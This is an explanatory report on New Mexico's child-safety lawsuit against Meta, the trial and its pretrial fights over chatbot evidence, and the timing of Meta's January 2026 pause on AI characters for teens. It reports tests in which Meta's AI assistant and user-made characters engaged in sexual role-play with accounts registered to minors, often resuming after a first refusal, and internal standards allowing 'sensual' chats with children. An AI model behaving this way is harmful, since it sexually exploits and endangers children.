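# The New Mexico child-safety trial against Meta and the timing of its January 2026 pause on AI characters for teens

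## Background: Meta's AI characters, their teenage users and the two trials of early 2026

*State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms* is a civil lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico accused Meta, which also owns Messenger and WhatsApp, of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation and of misleading the public about the danger. A jury trial opened in Santa Fe on 2 February 2026. Ten days earlier, Meta had announced that it would suspend teenagers' access worldwide to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. The company did not mention the trial in its announcement. The lawsuit was older than most of the characters and began as a case about recommendation algorithms and adult predators, so the link between the two events is less obvious than the dates suggest.

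### The characters, the assistant and AI Studio

Meta released its first chatbots of both kinds on 27 September 2023, as a test in the United States, and Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) sets out the difference between them. The Meta AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot. People ask it for facts, plans or pictures, and at launch it could search the web through Bing. The AI characters, 28 of them at first, had names, backstories and opinions, and Meta meant them for conversation more than for errands. Celebrities played some of them: Kendall Jenner was Billie, a "ride-or-die companion", and Snoop Dogg was a dungeon master. (A Reuters dispatch, DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), puts the chatbots' release in early 2024, which matches neither this launch nor the next one.)

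Meta opened AI Studio, its tool for making AI characters, to the American public on 29 July 2024, so that users could make characters too. They chose a name, personality, tone and picture, and could keep the character private, share it with friends or publish it for strangers to find on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web (Meta, 2024). On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters, saying it was shifting to products built on its newer AI, Muse Spark. Existing characters stayed active.

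The assistant and the characters can be hard to tell apart in use. Both ran on the same technology, and Meta had paid celebrities, including the wrestler-turned-actor John Cena and the actress Judi Dench, up to seven figures to use their voices for the assistant, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). A teenager chatting with the assistant in Cena's voice might well have taken it for a character. The distinction matters because in January 2026 Meta suspended the characters for teens but left the assistant available.

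Teenagers could use both Meta AI and the AI characters inside apps they already had. Meta AI was open to users from the age of 13, as Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, noted. It appeared in the search bar and behind a glowing circle in the corner of the screen. Reaching the characters took another step, through the messaging features or AI Studio. Late in 2024, the Journal reported, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved a rule barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters, after long lobbying by staff. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. By October 2025 teens could use only a limited group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* by Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang (2025).

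All of this depended on Meta knowing who was a teenager. A 15-year-old who had entered an adult's birthday got the adult product unless age prediction, software that estimates from other signals whether a user is under 18, detected the false age. In the spring of 2025, chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users, and those who talked to the personas mostly wanted companionship.

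### The disclosures of 2025

The Journal's article of 26 April 2025 made the chatbots a public controversy. Its reporters had learned that Meta staff were worried, and from January they held hundreds of test conversations, posing as users of different ages. The assistant took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often refused or changed the subject at first, but regularly resumed when asked to go back to the earlier scene. The reporters also tested user-made characters that Meta recommended as popular. The vast majority would enter sexual scenarios with adults, and some of these characters presented themselves as children.

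Meta called the testing manipulative and the use it depicted "hypothetical". The objection is fair as to frequency, since conversations steered by journalists cannot show what ordinary teenagers were getting, but it is weaker as to how hard the failures were to produce. Meta's spokesman spoke of people who spend hours manipulating the products, whereas the Journal quoted an employee's internal note that described failures "within a few prompts" even when the tester gave an age of 13. The note concerned red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its rules.

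Meta nevertheless built a version of the assistant that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers, and it sharply curbed explicit talk in the celebrity voices. In later tests the assistant often still went along when a user said they were underage, which suggests that the protection depended mainly on the registered birthday rather than the conversation. A month after the article, attorneys general's offices from 28 states sent Meta six questions about it in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). They asked, among other things, whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow romantic role-play. New Mexico, which was already suing Meta, did not sign.

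Reuters then obtained the written rules, which the Journal had not published. Its report of 14 August 2025, which Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, described an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the assistant and the other chatbots. The standards allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

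Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and conceded that the company had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations with minors. "Erroneous" is hard to accept at face value, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Stone could still be right in a narrower sense if the passages contradicted other Meta policies that prohibited sexualised role-play with minors. Meta declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old text.

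Two weeks later Common Sense Media published the results of its own tests and rated Meta AI, including the versions that act as companions, unsafe for anyone under 18. In October Meta promised parents a way to switch the characters off.

### The New Mexico case and the law behind it

The State of New Mexico, through its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta Platforms, Inc. on 5 December 2023 after an undercover investigation. Meta was the only defendant at trial. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe split the trial in two. In Phase 1, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury decided the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act. Biedscheid heard Phase 2, from 4 to 22 May, without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and, if so, what Meta had to do about it. He held most of the nuisance evidence back for Phase 2 to avoid confusing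 the jurors, as he explained in the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

The Unfair Practices Act (UPA) is New Mexico's consumer protection law. The main question under it was whether Meta's statements and omissions had misled people about the risks on its platforms. The law carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. According to an expert witness who drew on Meta's internal data, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. At the maximum penalty, one violation for each of those users would total nearly $1 billion.

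Public nuisance, an older idea, means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as public health or safety. Most of the New Mexico precedents concern things like a rowdy dance hall, a horse corral full of flies and a sewage plant that fouled the groundwater. Biedscheid quoted a standard illustration. If someone pollutes a stream and a hundred landowners along it lose the use of the water, that alone does not make the pollution a public nuisance. Pollution that kills the fish in a navigable stream is a public nuisance, because everybody loses the right to fish there.

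The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, in which a court orders measures to end the nuisance and the harm it is still causing, not compensation for past losses. Meta's lawyers compared this to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and cure the existing harm, but not to tear the factory down. The judge adopted the comparison and relied on it in ruling against Meta.

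Meta also relied on Section 230, the US federal provision that shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. New Mexico's courts apply it when the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material, and someone else supplied that material. A suit that blamed Meta for carrying predators' messages would have fallen under Section 230. The state's lawyers therefore sued over how Meta designed and maintained its products rather than over its role as a publisher, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case. Biedscheid agreed that Section 230 did not bar the nuisance claim.

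Chatbots fit the third condition badly because Meta's software writes the replies, even when a user invented the character. In August 2025, Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished for Reuters between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself, and said the law did not yet have the answers.

### The Los Angeles trial

Another jury was hearing a case against Meta in Los Angeles during the same weeks, and the two verdicts came a day apart. The Los Angeles plaintiff was one young woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had damaged her mental health, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. She sued both Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. Her argument was about design features that keep people watching, such as endless scroll and autoplay.

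Before the trial, Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* reported that chatbots were not an official part of the California addiction cases and that evidence about them should not be expected, although a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center thought jurors would have AI in mind anyway. In Santa Fe, however, the state had already won a ruling in November 2025 requiring Meta to produce chatbot records.

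On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). The center, whose co-director testified in Santa Fe, calls the outcomes of both trials "guilty verdicts", but the cases were civil, not criminal. The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

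### Timeline

The last entry below comes from a lawsuit separate from the child-safety case, in which New Mexico took Meta to trial over Facebook's privacy practices before a different judge, Francis Mathew. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations of the UPA, for a theoretical maximum of about $219.5 billion, and Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Courts & Justice* page.

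| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | New Mexico sues Meta over child safety | New Mexico First Judicial District Court |
| 21 June 2024 | The court refuses to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction over Meta | New Mexico First Judicial District Court |
| 29 July 2024 | Meta opens AI Studio to the US public | Meta |
| 26 April 2025 | The Journal publishes its chatbot tests | The Wall Street Journal |
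| 27 May 2025 | Attorneys general's offices from 28 states write to Meta | South Carolina Attorney General |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reveals the internal chatbot guidelines | Global News |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters | Mosseri and Wang |
| 7 November 2025 | New Mexico wins access to chatbot records | Axios |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces the pause for teens | Mosseri and Wang |
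| 26 January 2026 | Internal Meta messages about the chatbots become public | DZRH News |
| 2 February 2026 | Phase 1 opens in Santa Fe | New Mexico First Judicial District Court |
| 24 March 2026 | Phase 1 ends; the jury's penalties total $375 million | New Mexico First Judicial District Court |
| 25 March 2026 | The Los Angeles jury awards $6 million against Meta and YouTube | NYU Center for Cybersecurity |
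| 4–22 May 2026 | Biedscheid hears Phase 2 | New Mexico First Judicial District Court |
| 9 June 2026 | The Los Angeles judge lets the verdict stand | MediaPost |
| July 2026 | Meta and YouTube appeal the Los Angeles verdict | ABC News |
| 6 August 2026 | Biedscheid finds a public nuisance, orders a $567 million fund and restricts chatbots | New Mexico First Judicial District Court |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta ends the creation and editing of AI characters | Meta |
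| 21 October 2026 | Mathew orders Meta to pay $25 billion in the separate privacy case | New Mexico Political Report |

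## The 2023 complaint: what New Mexico accused Meta of

Torrez's complaint of 5 December 2023 ran to more than 200 pages. He sued Meta, Mark Zuckerberg personally, and several subsidiaries, including Instagram, LLC, according to his office's announcement on nm.news. Three of the four counts fell under the Unfair Practices Act, and the fourth was for public nuisance. KOB's *New Mexico AG sues Meta alleging inaction on child abuse and trafficking* reported that Torrez wanted a permanent injunction against the practices he described and $5,000 from each defendant for every violation of the Act.

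More than 40 state attorneys general had sued Meta that October over features they said hooked children and harmed their mental health. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Connects Children With Predators, New Mexico Says* (2023) noted that New Mexico made similar claims about addictive design. But Torrez, who had spent his career prosecuting internet crimes against children, put sexual exploitation first.

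### The decoy accounts

His investigators created accounts for four fictional children, all aged 14 or under. They gave Meta adult dates of birth to get around its age restrictions, as real children often do, according to Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety*. The posts still made it clear that the users were meant to be children. One account posted about losing a baby tooth and starting seventh grade.

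Two days after the investigators set up a decoy account for a 13-year-old girl, Meta's algorithms suggested she follow a Facebook account that posted adult pornography and had more than 119,000 followers. The state alleged that other users sent the decoys sexual images of children and offers to pay for sex. Meta's platforms also showed the decoys explicit posts even though they had expressed no interest in them, according to the state's account in *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (Poritz, 2026).

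The lawyers described a decoy Facebook account that investigators opened in August 2023 for Issa Bee, a fictitious 13-year-old New Mexico girl. The account soon had more than 6,700 followers, most of them men between 18 and 40, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation*. Men told her she was beautiful, often attaching explicit pictures, and one offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby".

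Investigators also created an account for Issa's fictional mother, 40-year-old Rosalind Cereceres. They wrote her as a "bad mother" and planted signs on the account that she was interested in trafficking her daughter, according to Fox Business' *Facebook and Instagram accused of allowing predators to share tips*. The state alleged that Meta neither detected nor disabled the account.

The decoy accounts all had adult birthdays, so they tested what happens to a child who has lied about her age and whether Meta notices when a supposed adult writes about baby teeth. If the state's allegations are accurate, Meta did badly on both. The decoys could not test the protections Meta had built for teenagers' accounts. They are also weaker evidence about the algorithms. A man could have found Issa through a search, a group or a friend's comment, and her follower count does not show how many men found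 her through Facebook's suggestions. Her mother's account was designed to attract traffickers, so the attention it drew is weak evidence of what an ordinary 13-year-old would encounter.

The state also made the broader claim that "certain child exploitative content" was over ten times more prevalent on Facebook and Instagram than on the adult sites Pornhub and OnlyFans. That ratio depends heavily on which content the investigators counted and how they searched for it, and it does not show who recommended the content or to whom.

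A second undercover operation began in December 2023, around the time of the filing. In May 2024, Torrez announced charges against three men who, he said, had used Meta's platforms to solicit sex with children. *Mark Zuckerberg’s request to be dropped from a lawsuit* (Montoya Bryan, 2024) reports that the men had connected with new decoys run by his department. These results came too late to be included in either version of the complaint.

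### How recommendations came into it

The state based its claim that Meta's own software brought adults and children together on how recommendation systems work. Instagram and Facebook suggest accounts and posts that a user is likely to engage with, based on the user's past activity. An adult who follows children will therefore see more children, and the system can suggest the adult's account to children. The state also treated Meta's lack of effective age checks, which might have kept the two groups apart, as a design choice. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified at trial that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests," including an interest in little girls.

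In June 2019 Meta staff examined inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram and reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who gain children's trust to abuse them. In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, the feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". Biedscheid cited both records, which were exhibits at the 2026 trial, in the findings of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. The state had raised the dangers of People You May Know in the complaint, but press accounts from January 2024 do not give either percentage.

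The 26% would be more informative if compared with the share of teenagers among the accounts that Instagram recommended to ordinary adults. The 80% comes from one employee and presumably covers only connections that Meta had already identified as breaking its rules. Still, both figures describe what Meta's systems recommended, which the decoys could barely measure.

### What Meta said and what its staff wrote

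In its UPA claims, the state alleged that Meta told the public its platforms were safe and good for children while its own employees and outside child-safety experts warned it otherwise.

The public first saw much of the support for this on 17 January 2024, in passages that had previously been blacked out. Ortutay (2024), in *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare*, described them for the Associated Press. The most substantial record was a July 2020 document called "Child Safety — State of Play (7/20)", which listed "immediate product vulnerabilities". Users had difficulty reporting disappearing videos, and Instagram lacked some safeguards that Facebook had. According to the state, Meta left contact open because it did not want to stop parents and older relatives on Facebook from reaching younger family members. The document described that reasoning as "less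 than compelling" and said Meta had sacrificed children's safety for a "big growth bet".

In a chat that same month, an employee asked what Meta was doing about grooming. A colleague answered "somewhere between zero and negligible" and added that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half", probably meaning the half-year. By contrast, Meta scrambled to respond when someone solicited an Apple executive's 12-year-old on the platform in 2020. One employee noted that this was the kind of thing that made Apple threaten to remove Meta from its App Store. The state's lawyers inferred that Meta could treat the problem as urgent when it had to. As late as March 2021, a staff presentation described the company as "underinvested" in dealing with the sexualisation of minors on Instagram, notably in comments on minors' posts.

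The state also had an internal Meta estimate that about 100,000 children a day experienced sexual harassment on the company's platforms. Montoya Bryan, who reported the estimate in May 2024, did not give its date. Its value as evidence depends on what the employees counted as harassment, but a parent would want to know even a rough number of that size before believing the apps were safe.

The chat is the most quotable of these records but probably not the best evidence, because "non-goal" may have described one team's targets for six months rather than a company decision. The State of Play document is more useful to a deception claim because its author named specific gaps on a specific date. The lawyers could compare those gaps with what Meta was telling parents at the time.

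On 9 January 2024 the state filed an amended complaint that extended the deception claim to advertisers. Walmart and Match Group, a dating-app company, had raised concerns with Meta about their advertisements running beside disturbing sexual content, according to Duffy's *Ads for Match Group and Walmart ran alongside disturbing content*. Torrez argued that Meta and Zuckerberg had deceived these companies and the public about how Meta placed advertisements and how well it could limit graphic content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused of Deception for Ads Next to Sexually Graphic Posts* (2024).

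### The claim about mental health

Some of the complaint had little to do with predators. The state alleged that Meta's algorithms were "addictive to young users" and weakened their ability to regulate themselves. It blamed the platforms for more suicides, withdrawal symptoms, social isolation and damage to body image, among other harms, according to Legal Newsline's *Meta argues New Mexico has no mental-health case against Facebook, Instagram* (2024). Torrez also argued that endless scroll and similar features increased the danger from predators by keeping children on the platforms for longer, according to Axios's summary (2025).

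Causation is harder to prove for depression than for harm from a stranger's message, because a teenager may be depressed for many reasons. Both sides later gave Biedscheid evidence that genes, family, friends and neighbourhood all matter. But a claim about the mental health of a whole generation fits public nuisance better than a list of individual crimes does.

### Pleading around Section 230

The deception counts had the easier route past Section 230. They concerned Meta's own statements about safety, not anything its users had posted.

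The design claims were easier to challenge, because the sexual messages and images came from other people, not Meta. The state's lawyers answered that they were suing over Meta's role in distributing that content through algorithms that spread sensational, addictive and harmful material. Serena Wheaton, an assistant attorney general, told Biedscheid that the issue was the design features and how people interact with them.

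Meta countered that Section 230 covered the case because many of the things New Mexico complained of, including sexual images, were posted by users and already prohibited by its rules. It cited a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had thrown out claims that Reddit let its users reach child sexual abuse material.

The disagreement is over whether recommending something is a form of publishing it. If an algorithm that ranks posts does the same job as a newspaper editor choosing what goes on the front page, then a suit over the ranking is a suit against a publisher. But when Facebook suggests a child's account to an adult stranger, Meta's software wrote that suggestion, not a user, and it can do harm even if the child's posts are innocent. That makes People You May Know a better example for the state than a feed of explicit pictures, where the pictures themselves cause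 most of the harm.

Courts had not settled whether Section 230 and the First Amendment barred such claims against social media companies. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco who was handling many of these lawsuits together dismissed some claims on those grounds but let others about design features go ahead.

### Meta's defence

When the blacked-out passages became public, Meta accused the state of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". That is partly true of any complaint, since plaintiffs choose what helps them, and remarks in a staff chat are especially easy to quote out of context. But in the statement Ortutay quoted, Meta did not deny that the messages were genuine, and it would be able to supply the missing context at trial.

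The company also pointed to its safety measures. In December 2023 it said it had more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents. Instagram had announced in March 2021 that it was restricting people over 19 from messaging minors. In January 2024, about a week before the passages became readable, Meta said it would start hiding posts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers. Meta said it used software to keep suspicious adults from finding or contacting children, and it reported exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. By 2026 it could also cite Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections.

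The investigators had registered their decoys as adults, so Meta could truthfully list its protections for teenagers even though Issa Bee had none of them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Meta should have recognised her as a child.

At trial, Meta's lawyers relied heavily on the argument that the company had disclosed the risks. In his opening statement on 9 February 2026, Kevin Huff told the jury that Meta had repeatedly warned parents, teenagers and everyone else that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, as Poritz reported. Donald Migliori, for the state, replied that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its platforms and knew internally that youth safety was not its corporate priority.

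Huff's argument answers the UPA claims but does little against the public nuisance claim, because warning people about a nuisance does not end it. Even under the UPA, a general warning that some harmful content slips through does not tell parents what the 2019 test found. After Phase 2, Biedscheid similarly found that Meta's enforcement reports on how common rule-breaking is on its platforms did not sufficiently disclose the risks to young users. The reports were hard to find, because the home page of Meta's website had no direct link to the section that holds them. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, had testified that the reports measure Meta's performance against its own ability to detect violations, so they miss whatever Meta fails to detect.

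### The rulings that let the case proceed

Meta first tried to move the case to federal court, arguing in a notice filed on 18 December 2023 that the claims raised questions of federal law on child sex trafficking and pornography. Judge Margaret Strickland sent the case back to Santa Fe on 5 February 2024. According to Legal Newsline's *Judge: Nothing federal about New Mexico's child-danger lawsuit against Meta* (2024), she reasoned that the state could win without proving that anyone had broken a federal law.

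Back in state court, Meta moved to dismiss on 1 March. It invoked Section 230 and argued that New Mexico had no jurisdiction because its platforms were available worldwide, it had not aimed its conduct at New Mexicans in particular, and its only business in the state was a data centre. It also argued that public nuisance law does not cover legal products, or injuries to individuals rather than to the public at large.

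Biedscheid rejected the motion on 30 May 2024. In his later findings, he dated the jurisdiction ruling to 21 June, probably because a written order followed the hearing. A spokeswoman for Torrez's department told the Rio Rancho Observer that the state had prevailed on every ground, including Section 230. A motion to dismiss tests only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that any of them were.

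Judge Biedscheid dismissed Zuckerberg as a defendant, though he said this could change with the evidence. That left Meta to answer for what the state had described as decisions by its executives.

The case then entered discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must give the other relevant records. In September 2024 the court granted New Mexico's request to order Meta to preserve relevant documents, and within weeks each side asked the judge to make the other produce more, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico v. Meta, Inc. and Mark Zuckerberg* (2024).

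At a hearing on 12 January 2026, Biedscheid rejected Meta's last attempts to have the case dismissed and kept the trial set for 2 February, KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation* reported. Torrez said the ruling allowed all of his claims to proceed. Meta would face a jury in three weeks unless it settled or won a delay. It announced the pause on AI characters eleven days after the hearing.

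### Whether the complaints mentioned chatbots

Chatbots were not a recognisable part of New Mexico's allegations against Meta in 2023 and January 2024. Ortutay, Montoya Bryan, Legal Newsline and Tech Policy Press all described the allegations without mentioning chatbots, as did the New Mexico Department of Justice when it summarised its four counts in 2026. That summary covers deceptive safety claims, recommendation algorithms, missing age checks, addictive design and public nuisance. The complaint runs to more than 200 pages and may refer to chatbots somewhere, but any mention would have been minor.

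The absence is unsurprising given the dates. Investigators opened Issa Bee's account in August 2023, the month before Meta released its first AI characters, and Torrez sued about ten weeks after that release. The state amended its complaint more than six months before AI Studio opened to the American public, so the complaint could not have described the user-made characters that later caused much of the alarm.

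The legal theory could still apply to chatbots, because it concerned how Meta designed its products in general, not just feeds and friend suggestions, and what it told people about their safety. After reporters showed in 2025 that Meta's bots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to children, the state had an obvious reason to ask Meta for its chatbot records.

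## The pretrial dispute over chatbot evidence

### How chatbots entered the case

In August 2025, a week after Reuters revealed Meta's internal chatbot rules, Torrez told Axios that his lawsuit described how "Meta's lax policies, algorithms, and AI chatbots" had created a marketplace for predators. Chatbots had at most a minor place in the lawsuit, so his statement reflected the case he hoped to try more than the complaint itself. In the reply that Axios printed, Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever discussed predators, detection technology and cooperation with police but did not mention chatbots.

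Torrez could still get Meta's chatbot records after the Reuters report came out because discovery in the New Mexico case ran until December 2025. Discovery had already ended in the big California cases over social media, so the report came too late to shape document requests there.

The state apparently never added a separate chatbot claim. Biedscheid's findings mention one amended complaint, from January 2024. Adding a claim so close to trial would have given Meta a good reason to ask for a delay. The state's lawyers could avoid that by using chatbots as further evidence for their existing claims, but Meta could then argue that chatbots were irrelevant to those claims.

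### The fight over the records

The rules of discovery favour the side asking for documents. A party can seek any evidence that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI case amplifies tension between discovery, privacy* (2025). "Proportional" means the work of finding and reviewing the records must be reasonable given how much they are likely to help. The records do not have to be admissible at trial, since lawyers often have to read a document before they know whether it proves anything. If the other side refuses to produce them, the judge can order it to.

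Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* described two motions filed by New Mexico. The state said Meta had refused to "fully produce" its internal chatbot records, which suggests that Meta had handed over some of them. The state also wanted testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with its research on youth safety, but Meta would not consent to a subpoena for him. In emails to the state, Meta's lawyers wrote that the records and Sattizahn's testimony were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order.

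Meta opposed producing the chatbot records in a filing on 10 October 2025. According to Axios, the company argued that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the lawsuit, and that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for fact discovery (the gathering of documents and witness testimony) and four months until trial.

The objection about scope had some merit, because a chatbot that talks about sex with a teenager is a different danger from the adult predators in the complaint. But the characters ran inside the apps the state was suing over. If an employee warned that a chatbot would enter a sexual role-play with a 13-year-old, that warning bears on the deception claim even though no predator was involved.

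The chatbot records bear only on what Meta said after the chatbots existed. A warning from 2024 cannot show that Meta misled anyone in 2021. The records could therefore strengthen the claim mainly for the last two years or so before trial.

The complaint about time is harder to judge. A company of Meta's size discusses a product in emails, chats and presentations across many teams, and lawyers must check all of it for privileged material before handing it over. Two months is a short time for that. But the state could hardly have asked about the internal rules before Reuters revealed them in August. Meta also had to answer similar questions from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, which had demanded information about chatbots and children from Meta and six other companies. Much depends on how many records the state wanted, which neither Axios nor Business Insider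 reported.

The state won at a hearing on 7 November 2025, four weeks after Meta's filing. By then, both sides had only about a month left for fact discovery.

Axios reported at the time that it was "not yet clear" what Meta would have to produce, and no list seems to have become public since. The best clue is the state's court filing of 26 January 2026. According to DZRH News, it made public emails and messages between Meta employees about the chatbots, which New Mexico had obtained through discovery. Meta may have handed over some of these in its earlier, partial production rather than in response to the November ruling.

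### What a record has to pass before it affects a verdict

The November ruling allowed the state's lawyers to read the records. Showing them to jurors required a separate decision by a judge under the rules of evidence. A judge may exclude a properly requested document, perhaps because it concerns a side issue or repeats a rumour that nobody can confirm.

The jury answers questions about the claims, which came from the complaint and the UPA, rather than ruling on each document it sees. The findings of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court quote the instruction Biedscheid gave jurors at the end of Phase 1 on how to count violations. They had to determine how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. The instruction contains no separate question about chatbots. A juror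 could treat a chatbot record as proof that Meta had hidden a risk, but could not penalise Meta simply for releasing a bad chatbot.

Meta had tried to keep the claims from reaching a jury. The requests that Biedscheid turned down on 12 January 2026 were motions for summary judgment, according to the New Mexico Political Report. In such a motion, a party asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Biedscheid denied all of them, which sent the claims to the jury but did not settle which exhibits the jurors would see.

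Meta responded to that ruling by saying it was "confident the evidence will show our longstanding commitment to supporting young people", KANW reported. The statement also praised Teen Accounts and the tools that let parents manage their children's use. Meta was entitled to tell jurors the same thing, but doing so would make evidence about its chatbots harder to exclude. If Meta cited its protections for teenagers as proof of good faith, the state would want to ask how well they worked on a product teenagers were using.

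### The motions in limine

On 22 January 2026, eleven days before the trial and the day before Meta announced the pause, WIRED reported on Meta's motions in limine, its pretrial requests that the judge keep certain evidence or arguments from the jury. Meta asked Biedscheid to exclude:

- mention of its AI chatbots;
- certain studies and articles about social media and young people's mental health;
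- mention of a recent, widely reported case about a teenager's suicide and social media content;
- references to Meta's financial resources;
- references to employees' personal activities;
- references to Zuckerberg's time as a student at Harvard.

Before almost every large civil trial, both sides ask the judge to exclude evidence. Several of Meta's requests were unremarkable, although Somatirtha's *Meta Fights to Block Evidence as New Mexico Child Safety Trial Nears* described the company as "moving aggressively". Lawyers often try to keep a defendant's wealth from jurors, who might base a penalty on what the company can afford. Zuckerberg was no longer a defendant, so his student days had little bearing on what Instagram had told parents in New Mexico.

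Meta objected that the chatbot evidence was irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the claim more or less likely. Nearly everything a plaintiff offers is meant to hurt the defendant, so prejudice is unfair only when the evidence could lead jurors to decide on an improper ground, such as disgust. The judge weighs that danger against how much the evidence proves, and can also exclude evidence that would mainly confuse the jury.

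Judge Carolyn Kuhl had just weighed evidence this way in Los Angeles, according to MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026). She allowed testimony about bullying by other children but barred the graphic sexual details and explicit rumours about one young plaintiff. The lawyers had to describe the bullying in general terms so that jurors would learn of it without being inflamed. She also excluded evidence about the social media habits of another plaintiff's father because it proved very little.

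Meta's worry about the chatbot evidence was reasonable. Jurors would likely be very angry to hear about a company's software engaging in sexual role-play with a child, and they would also set the penalties. Some might punish Meta for the chatbots without asking whether it had misled anyone. Most of the case concerned posts, messages and friend suggestions, and Biedscheid was already wary of confusing the jury.

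The state had a good argument that the chatbots were relevant, at least for recent years. In Phase 1, jurors had to consider the risks "existing on or created by" Meta's platforms and whether Meta had disclosed them, and the chatbots were on those platforms. A blanket ban on mentioning the chatbots would have given jurors an incomplete account of the risks a teenager faced on Instagram in 2025, while leaving Meta's lawyers free to describe its safety tools.

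The two legal scholars WIRED consulted thought Meta's requests were unusually broad. That breadth is a weakness, because a judge can limit inflammatory evidence without excluding the whole subject. Biedscheid could have kept the transcripts out but let witnesses say that Meta's own staff had warned about sexual conversations, much as Kuhl had done with the bullying. With that option available, a ban on the word "chatbot" would be hard to justify, though it would be easier if the state had planned to spend days on chatbots in a trial about something else.

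In July 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, faulted Meta for the same thing in a different case. She found all five of its motions to restrict evidence from four states suing over addictive design overbroad and denied them, including one to exclude evidence that Meta had failed to warn users, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026). Her decision did not bind Biedscheid and came after his jury had been dismissed, but it suggests that a judge might well share the scholars' objection.

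### What happened to the chatbot request

No ruling by Biedscheid on the chatbot request appears to have been reported. Courtroom View Network's video of the trial, *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), is unlikely to contain one, because it covers only what happened in front of the jury, and lawyers normally argue about excluding evidence when the jurors are out of the room.

Chatbot evidence did come up during Phase 1. On 16 February 2026, the computer scientist Damon McCoy, an expert witness, told the court that internal documents showed Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). He also cited the company's own tests of its chatbots (NYU, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*). The state had fought for internal records of this kind in the autumn.

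Meta therefore did not get a complete and lasting ban. Biedscheid may have denied the request, or granted part of it and limited what witnesses could say. He may also have changed his ruling during the trial, which judges can do when one side's testimony makes an excluded subject relevant. Some evidence about mental health was also admitted, including testimony about social media addiction from Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, on 23 February, but Biedscheid may still have excluded some of the studies that Meta had objected to.

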